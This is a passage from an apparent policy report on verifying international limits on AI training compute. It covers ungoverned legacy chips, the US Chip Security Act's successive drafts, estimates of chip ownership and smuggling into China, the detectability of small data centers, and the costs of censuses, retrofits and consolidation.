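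Chip retirement reduces the share much less than growth does. If owners retire a fraction r of the legacy chips each year, the share becomes ((1 − r) / G)^t. The hardware faults in Meta's Llama 3 run imply a loss of at most 9% a year. With that loss rate and 2.5-fold growth, the share after three years would be 5%, compared with 6% if no chips were retired.

The amount of ungoverned hardware can fall only when old chips are retired or have governance mechanisms added. The next table assumes a cutover at the end of 2026, no exemptions and 2.5-fold growth in sales. It compares chip lifetimes of three and six years, both from Epoch AI's range, and assumes every chip is retired exactly at the end of its lifetime.

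| End of | Ungoverned, three-year life (million H100e) | Share | Ungoverned, six-year life (million H100e) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 47 | 100% | 49 | 100% |
| 2027 | 42 | 37% | 49 | 40% |
| 2028 | 29 | 10% | 49 | 16% |
| 2029 | 0 | 0% | 47 | 6% |
| 2030 | 0 | 0% | 42 | 2% |

The two lifetimes give similar ungoverned shares through 2028 but very different amounts after that. With a six-year life, the ungoverned 6% at the end of 2029 would still be 47 million H100e, in theory enough for about 250 simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's.

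Under a treaty that lets the frontier advance, that amount would soon matter less. The largest runs of 2026 need about 483,000 H100s by Nesov's estimate. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, one in 2029 would need about 60 million, more than the whole legacy stock. (Fivefold growth is twice as fast as the growth in chips, so it may not last that long.)

Under a fixed limit, the same amount of hardware would matter more each year as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, matching Grok 4 would take only about 7,000 H100s by the end of 2029, and the legacy stock would be enough for nearly 7,000 such runs.

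### What a year of delay costs

The legacy stock grows by a factor of G each year until the cutover. The ungoverned share starts at 100% whenever the cutover comes and then falls along the same curve, so a graph of the share alone would show a later cutover as a shift to the right but would not show the larger stock.

If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises about 8% a month. At the end of 2026, that monthly increase is about 4 million H100e, so a one-month delay would add over 20 times the hardware in the Grok 4 example.

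| Years from the end of 2026 until the cutover | Legacy stock at 1.5-fold growth (million H100e) | Legacy stock at 2.5-fold growth (million H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 49 | 49 |
| 1 | 74 | 120 |
| 2 | 110 | 310 |
| 3 | 170 | 770 |
| 5 | 370 | 4,800 |

The last figure, 4.8 billion H100e, is unrealistic. With chips as efficient as the B200, a data center needs just under a kilowatt per H100e, so that many would draw about 4.6 terawatts. Even chips four times as efficient would need more than twice the average electricity use of the United States, which is roughly half a terawatt. Growth would have to slow well before then, which would keep the legacy stock smaller but make its share fall more slowly after the cutover.

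The length of the delay would depend on the mechanism. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that most of the verification methods they reviewed would need years of research and development. Their most encouraging estimate is for one version of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and checks what it does. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that changes to AI hardware or software take a long time to reach commercial production, so research has to start before governments need the results.

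Neither report gives a date by which every new chip could carry a mechanism that rival states trust. A lead time of two years is an optimistic assumption, because Scher and Thiergart allow about that long for design and testing alone, and five years is a cautious one. If work began at the end of 2026 and the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the ungoverned share would fall to 10% in mid-2031 with a two-year lead time and in mid-2034 with a five-year one. With 1.5-fold growth, the dates would be 2034 and 2037.

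Buyers could make the legacy stock even larger by stockpiling hardware before the deadline, as Chinese buyers did with high-bandwidth memory before the American restrictions. If a government announced the cutover date two years ahead, buyers would have two years to stockpile.

A weaker mechanism could start much sooner. A regulator who trusts NVIDIA could require its existing attestation on new chips within months. The regulator would then at least know which chips existed when a better mechanism became available.

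### What the Chip Security Act would cover

The American bill that comes closest to setting a cutover date follows this quicker course and aims to stop smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, sponsors the bill in the House. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026), which he offered as an addition to the annual defense bill, contains a full version. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a country such as China.

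Because the rule covers transfers, it could also apply to some legacy chips. An H100 that a Malaysian company bought in 2023 would probably need a mechanism if the company passed it to another user in 2028, but would not need one if it stayed with the company.

The June text leaves out three kinds of hardware that matter to a verifier:

- all chips in the United States
- server CPUs
- products not designed or marketed for data centers, which would exempt gaming cards

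The June text lets Commerce rely on audits, inventories, an American company's statements that it can account for all the chips it controls, or a location check. In a location check, a trusted server measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A quick answer proves that the chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. Only the location check uses a feature of the chip, and it shows where the chip is but not what it computes.

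News reports can make the bill sound stricter than this. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes it as requiring chipmakers to track their processors' locations and alert the government if they suspect diversion.

The act does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that involves physical changes to the hardware. That makes the one-year deadline realistic, since software can check location on chips already in production. But it also means the act would not speed up the stronger mechanisms that need newly designed chips.

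Commerce could also waive the requirements if it concluded that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to conclude that its other export powers had not solved the problems caused by a large supply of foreign chips outside the rule. Rapid growth in Chinese production could therefore both add to the ungoverned stock and weaken the rule for American chips.

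The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the extra work of running the program would take ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Ten people could process licenses and reports, but they could not inspect many data centers themselves.

### How the text changed

The bill was stricter when Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Rehman compared the two versions and suspects that pressure from the chip industry caused the substitute's longer deadlines, but offers no direct evidence.

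| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for basic mechanisms | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What they must do | verify the chip's location | show whether someone has diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" | show whether someone has diverted the chip, as far as fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Commerce's study of stronger mechanisms | within 1 year | within 2 years | within 2 years |
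| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | it must require them within 2 more years | it may require them within 2 more years | it may require them within 2 more years |

The 2025 bill required the study of stronger mechanisms to examine "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip was doing. The June 2026 text drops this requirement, a change that matters especially for monitoring AI training. Commerce could still look at these methods under a general clause about preventing unauthorized use, but it wouldn't have to.

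The duty to report problems also became weaker. In the March version, the final rule had to require companies to tell Commerce when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June version allows the rule to include this requirement but does not mandate it.

Rehman calculates that stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after enactment, which would be the end of 2030 if the act became law in December 2026. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would by then be almost 40 times larger than it is now. Rehman also objects that the act lets Commerce record each exported chip's location and user but doesn't require it to, even though such a record could later help verify a treaty.

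### Where the act stands

The act has come close to passing as part of the defense bill. The chairman's package of changes to the Senate version would include the act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), which Senator Jim Banks's office published in July. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) reported in late November that the House had passed its version without comparable chip-export provisions. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the provisions in the final bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

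Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval the act needed, approved it on 3 December. Eastland reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that negotiators made minimal changes to the act. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, so it may differ from Huizenga's June amendment. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

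### What an export rule does to the share

Most of the world's AI chips never fall under an export rule. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. If new chips went to the same places, a rule on American exports would not cover the 72% that stayed in the United States or the chips made by Chinese companies, which together make up about three quarters of new capacity.

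With an exempt share of 75%, the ungoverned share would still be 77% three years after the cutover and would never fall below 75%. If the same rule also covered chips in the United States, only Chinese chips would be exempt, and the ungoverned share would fall to 10% in the same three years.

Even the remaining quarter would be governed only in a loose sense, because an American regulator might learn where those chips were but not whether anyone had used them for training. If a chip counted as governed only when it had a mechanism to report what it had computed, the exempt share under the act as drafted in June would be 100%.

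## How much ungoverned hardware could inspectors find or bring under control?

Far more ungoverned hardware exists than anyone could use unnoticed. Most of it sits in data centers owned by a few very large companies, where inspectors with permission to enter could count it. A cheater needs chips that inspectors don't know about or whose work they can't check, as well as a building and a power supply that attract no attention.

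### Who owns the chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, and report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Chinese customers own 1.12 million of the rest, and smaller companies and unknown owners have the other 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

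These numbers are in H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure computing power rather than count chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, or 25% of the world total, which makes the total about 20 million. ChinaTalk quotes the total in the same unit. Inspectors, however, have to count physical chips, and a million H100e could be a million H100s or only 400,000 of NVIDIA's B300s. Either would be enough for five training runs the size of Grok 4's.

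"Traced" is also too strong a word, because Epoch AI did not follow individual chips to their buyers. It estimated each large customer's share of NVIDIA's revenue from NVIDIA's statements to investors, analysts' reports and the customers' own capital spending, and divided NVIDIA's output in those proportions. This method identifies the biggest owners well, but it would not reveal a few hundred thousand missing chips. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs alone ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, a wider gap than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for. In April 2026 Epoch AI also corrected its "Other" category, which it had overstated by about a million H100e by not properly subtracting Oracle's chips.

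Most owners in that category are not secretive. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists neoclouds, computing projects backed by governments outside the United States, companies that buy their own chips, and scientific laboratories. Tesla, for example, told investors that it had 120,000 H100e. A register would probably identify many of these owners quickly.

Inspectors can know who owns chips without knowing who uses them or where they are. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers only ownership, and the *FAQ* states that the project does not track which countries the chips are in. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100e, a million more than it thinks are inside China, because they also rent chips abroad. Someone else may also control the named owner. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that at least two of NVIDIA's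 California customers have Chinese owners.

### How small can a hidden data center be?

Inspectors could also look for the buildings that house the hardware. Epoch AI has searched permits, company documents and satellite images for the largest AI data centers. The sites it found hold about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and Koopmanschap and Barten say its cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes it from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100e might cover only 2,000 square meters but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a building that small with this equipment would look unusual from above. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary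 businesses.

| Size (H100e) | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide at or above this power | Training computation in 90 days (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | between 1,325 and 30,000 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000–30,000 | 2.7 × 10^23 |

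The last column uses the assumptions of the Grok 4 example. A site of 1,000 H100s would be hard to pick out, and in 90 days it could do nearly three times the computation Scher and colleagues would allow. To match Grok 4 in 90 days, a developer would need about 19 sites of 10,000 H100s each, even if the links between them caused no losses.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities above 10,000 H100e, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis, which used a program by Joshua Clymer to pick out data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four buildings are too few to show where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better. But newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the computing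 power that fits under 10 megawatts will grow.

Electricity records could provide a separate check, because AI data centers draw almost the same power day and night. However, so do smelters, cold-storage warehouses and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States has 137 such mines. The utility would also have to cooperate, and its records would miss any power an owner generated itself. Network surveillance would help less, because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment have to be near the site, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

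All these results assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e, although they call this range very uncertain and think the largest sites would be difficult to conceal. A site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run the size of Grok 4's in under six months.

Scher and Thiergart also doubt that inspectors could reliably find secret data centers, except perhaps those with more than 50,000 chips. They would rather track the chips. If inspectors could track every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began, and any chips they missed would eventually wear out.

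### What smuggling shows

Smuggling into China is the best evidence of how many chips can disappear from legal channels. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world total and enough for three or four training runs the size of Grok 4's.

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One starts with chips that left legal channels. Indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025 describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate and that investigators detected about a quarter of all diversion, in line with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those two assumptions alone would give

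282,000 × 0.8 / 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's median for this method is lower, about 530,000, partly because Epoch AI allows for the chance that many chips in the two largest cases never reached China. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

The other estimate is based on the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, some with a few dozen chips and others with thousands. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

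ChinaTalk's earlier estimate of 452,000 H100e falls well within Epoch AI's range. This agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk built its figure on a 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, and Epoch AI modeled its black-market calculation on the same study.

Two cases account for almost 90% of the H100e in Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The second case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 GPUs. NVIDIA could list only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

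Later reports give mixed evidence on whether Megaspeed's chips reached China. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation whose sources said many of the chips went there. In late 2024, American officials found chips still in their boxes at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia. Mint's *Inside Megaspeed’s $13.3 billion AI deals* describes a Reuters investigation of 110 internal documents, which contained no evidence that any hardware reached China. Megaspeed has said it complies with all applicable laws.

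No later source gives a new total, but several support the view that smuggling was large. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, citing Bloomberg, reports that American officials believe smugglers have taken at least 115,000 restricted chips into China. If all were Blackwells, that would be about 290,000 H100e, the bottom of Epoch AI's range. NVIDIA's chief executive said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that he told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA's chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but the developers could have rented those chips abroad.

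Public records cover only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted chips in Chinese university purchases over about six months and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 per chip, that comes to roughly 500 chips, around a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

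The 3.36 million H100e with smaller or unknown owners probably already includes the smuggled chips. Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA's largest customers kept everything they bought, and that smugglers mostly worked through server makers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. If so, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of that category by Epoch's central estimate.

Legal exports can also put chips beyond a foreign inspector's reach. The US government licensed nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. A license doesn't guarantee delivery, but if the chips were all H200s and all arrived, they would exceed the central estimate for smuggling up to the end of 2025.

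The cases also show how inspections can fail. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that NVIDIA and Supermicro often leave site checks to local salespeople, who have a reason not to find problems, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of working with smugglers. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly moved labels from real servers to dummies to fool inspectors. NVIDIA's own export compliance team has only about three dozen people, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

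Simple comparisons would have raised suspicion earlier. Someone found the Megaspeed gap by comparing import records with an inventory. In the Supermicro case, officials told Bloomberg that the buyer in Thailand lacked the 100 megawatts of data-center space its servers would have needed. NVIDIA replied that a start-up's growth plan is not a warning sign.

### A census of existing chips

Inspectors have several ways to bring existing chips under control, including retrofits, monitoring devices and consolidation. Multiplying two published figures gives the cost per chip for retrofits, but nobody has published a cost for monitoring devices or consolidation.

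| Remedy | Cost | Lead time | What it leaves uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census and register | small | under a year | undeclared chips; what declared chips compute |
| Retrofit | perhaps $1,500–3,000 per H100 | two to three years | chips the census missed |
| Separate monitoring devices | unknown | some parts soon, others need years of research | work that power and network readings can't identify |
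| Replacement | about $30,000 per H100 | over three years | old chips that owners keep or resell |
| Consolidation in monitored sites | unknown | possible now, but slow to complete | groups of chips below the size limit; hidden sites |

Aarne and Petrie propose a census using chip makers' sales records and any government registers. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in large data centers and already keep records for export controls. Scher and Thiergart rate a register of owners and locations as highly feasible within a year.

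Inspectors could check the declarations by sampling. If an owner had secretly moved 1% of its declared chips, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspectors would have to choose the chips themselves and visit all of an owner's sites at about the same time, so that nobody could move chips between sites. Checking labels is not enough, as the dummy servers showed, but Hopper and Blackwell chips carry factory-installed keys, so an inspector could have a chip sign a fresh message, which a dummy could not do. Scher and Thiergart warn that it is unclear how well those keys would withstand a state that tried to extract them.

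Sampling works only for declared chips. The next table shows how much of a stock of 40 million H100e a census would miss. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right that about a million of 20.2 million H100e would remain unaccounted for, coverage would be about 95%.

| Share of the stock the census finds | H100e left out | Simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4's | Simultaneous runs of 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
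| 95% | 2 million | 11 | 540 |
| 99% | 400,000 | 2 | 110 |
| 99.9% | 40,000 | 0.2 | 11 |
| 99.99% | 4,000 | 0.02 | 1 |

Many owners would hold the missing chips, so no single developer could use them all. But a census good enough to rule out a secret frontier run would still miss enough chips for runs at the EU's threshold. Aarne and Petrie hope to reduce the unaccounted amount to the level of other marginal sources such as gaming cards, which they would exempt. They concede that perfect coverage would be very difficult, partly because governments could press companies to falsify their records.

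### Retrofits and separate devices

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they can add a secure processor to it. Scher and Thiergart describe one that would share a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, and the enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. They estimate that development would take one to two years, and mass production and installation another year. That is faster than designing a new AI chip with the same protection, because the added processor can be much slower and simpler than the chip it monitors.

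The cost of such devices is uncertain. Aarne and Petrie use 5% and 10% of a chip's price as examples of an acceptable overhead. At $30,000 per H100, that would be $1,500 to $3,000 per chip, or $6 billion to $12 billion for 4 million H100s.

The value of a retrofit depends on how long the chips last. A three-year retrofit starting at the end of 2026 would finish at the end of 2029. If chips last three years, all of today's chips would be out of service by then. If they last six, 47 million of the 49 million H100e would still be running, and the retrofit would be worth the money.

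Monitoring devices outside the chip, such as the power meters and network taps that Baker and colleagues discuss, don't require anyone to trust the chip's manufacturer. They could work on Ampere chips, TPUs and Huawei's Ascends. Scher and Thiergart propose a version that limits the data entering or leaving a small cluster, such as a group of 128 chips. They think it needs physical access to the site but only minor changes to existing technology.

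Inspectors would find it harder to work out from such readings what a large cluster is doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption alone would reveal training that a state was trying to disguise. They suggest that data centers log their work and that inspectors rerun a sample of it, until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation.

That standard is demanding for large sites. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 800,000 H100-hours at 35% utilization. A data center with 100,000 H100s provides 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of them to rule out such a run. To rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP, they would have to account for about 99.1%. Ordinary gaps in the records, such as idle time and repairs, could easily exceed 0.1%.

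### Replacement and consolidation

Replacing old chips with new ones that contain trusted mechanisms would be the most thorough remedy and by far the most expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the B300's price of $43,000, or about $17,000 per H100e, replacing the whole current stock of about 40 million H100e would cost nearly $700 billion. It would also take about 17 months of the world's chip output at the 2026 rate.

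Scher and Thiergart think that new chips secure against a state would take at least two more years to develop, and then more than a year to make up most of the stock. Inspectors would also have to watch the old chips being destroyed, because resold chips are harder to trace than chips that stay where they are.

Consolidation moves chips without modifying them. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, owners would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, and cameras, power readings and network measurements would track what the chips did. If inspectors couldn't verify a chip's work, the operator would turn the chip off, and inspectors would keep checking that it stayed off. In the worst case, the operator could cut power to the whole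 site from a single point.

Scher and Thiergart note that companies could still own their chips and users could still rent them over the internet. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, much of it in large data centers, so most of the disruption would fall on smaller owners. The smaller owners' 3.36 million H100e would need about 3.4 gigawatts of monitored space, although many of these chips are probably already in large commercial sites.

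Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and cost about half a million dollars, but even a limit this low would leave some legal hardware ungoverned. Twenty-five groups of 15 H100s would contain enough chips for a run of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, if the slow links between them did not reduce performance. To close that gap, the limit would have to apply to all the chips one owner controls, and inspectors would need the census to know who owns which chips.

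### Objections on security, secrecy and sovereignty

A government might fear that a monitoring device from a rival contained a back door that let the rival steal data or shut down the government's chips. Aarne and Petrie take this concern seriously, citing the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Alternatively, each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors gave different answers.

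Aarne and Petrie think this would work better for software and circuit designs, which experts can check afterwards, than for the tamper-proof enclosure. The science of physical defenses is less mature, and their hidden weaknesses are harder to find. They suggest nesting several enclosures, each supplied by a different side.

A register of addresses would also reveal to an enemy where a country's computing power is. Scher and Thiergart point out that on-chip location checks might reveal only a chip's general area, but a census that relies on physical inspection can't offer the same protection.

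Companies would worry about trade secrets, and inspections that reveal more about training put more of those secrets at risk. Inspectors can count chips, watch them on camera and limit network speeds without seeing any code or model weights. Checking what the chips computed is harder. Rerunning a sample of the work would require a data center that all parties trusted not to leak it, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

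Sovereignty is the hardest objection to answer, because states rarely let foreigners into military or intelligence sites. Aarne and Petrie accept that no census could conclusively prove that a government has no secret data center. They would rely on intelligence agencies to look for one, as agencies have pointed nuclear inspectors to undeclared sites, and expect agencies to notice if a rival's AI researchers suddenly changed their behavior. Scher and Thiergart cite nuclear treaties as a precedent for cameras and shared monitoring, but assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to accept such access.

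An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could cover most of the world's AI chips, even though the chips have many owners. Epoch AI estimates that American and Chinese companies own at least three quarters of the world's AI computing power, although some of their data centers are in other countries. But the agreement would also make the two governments the main suspects. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze how the two countries would check each other's enforcement, or what should happen after inspectors find a violation. Aarne and Petrie assume that the threat of retaliation would deter cheating, but this is less certain when the cheater hosts a large share of the world's chips.
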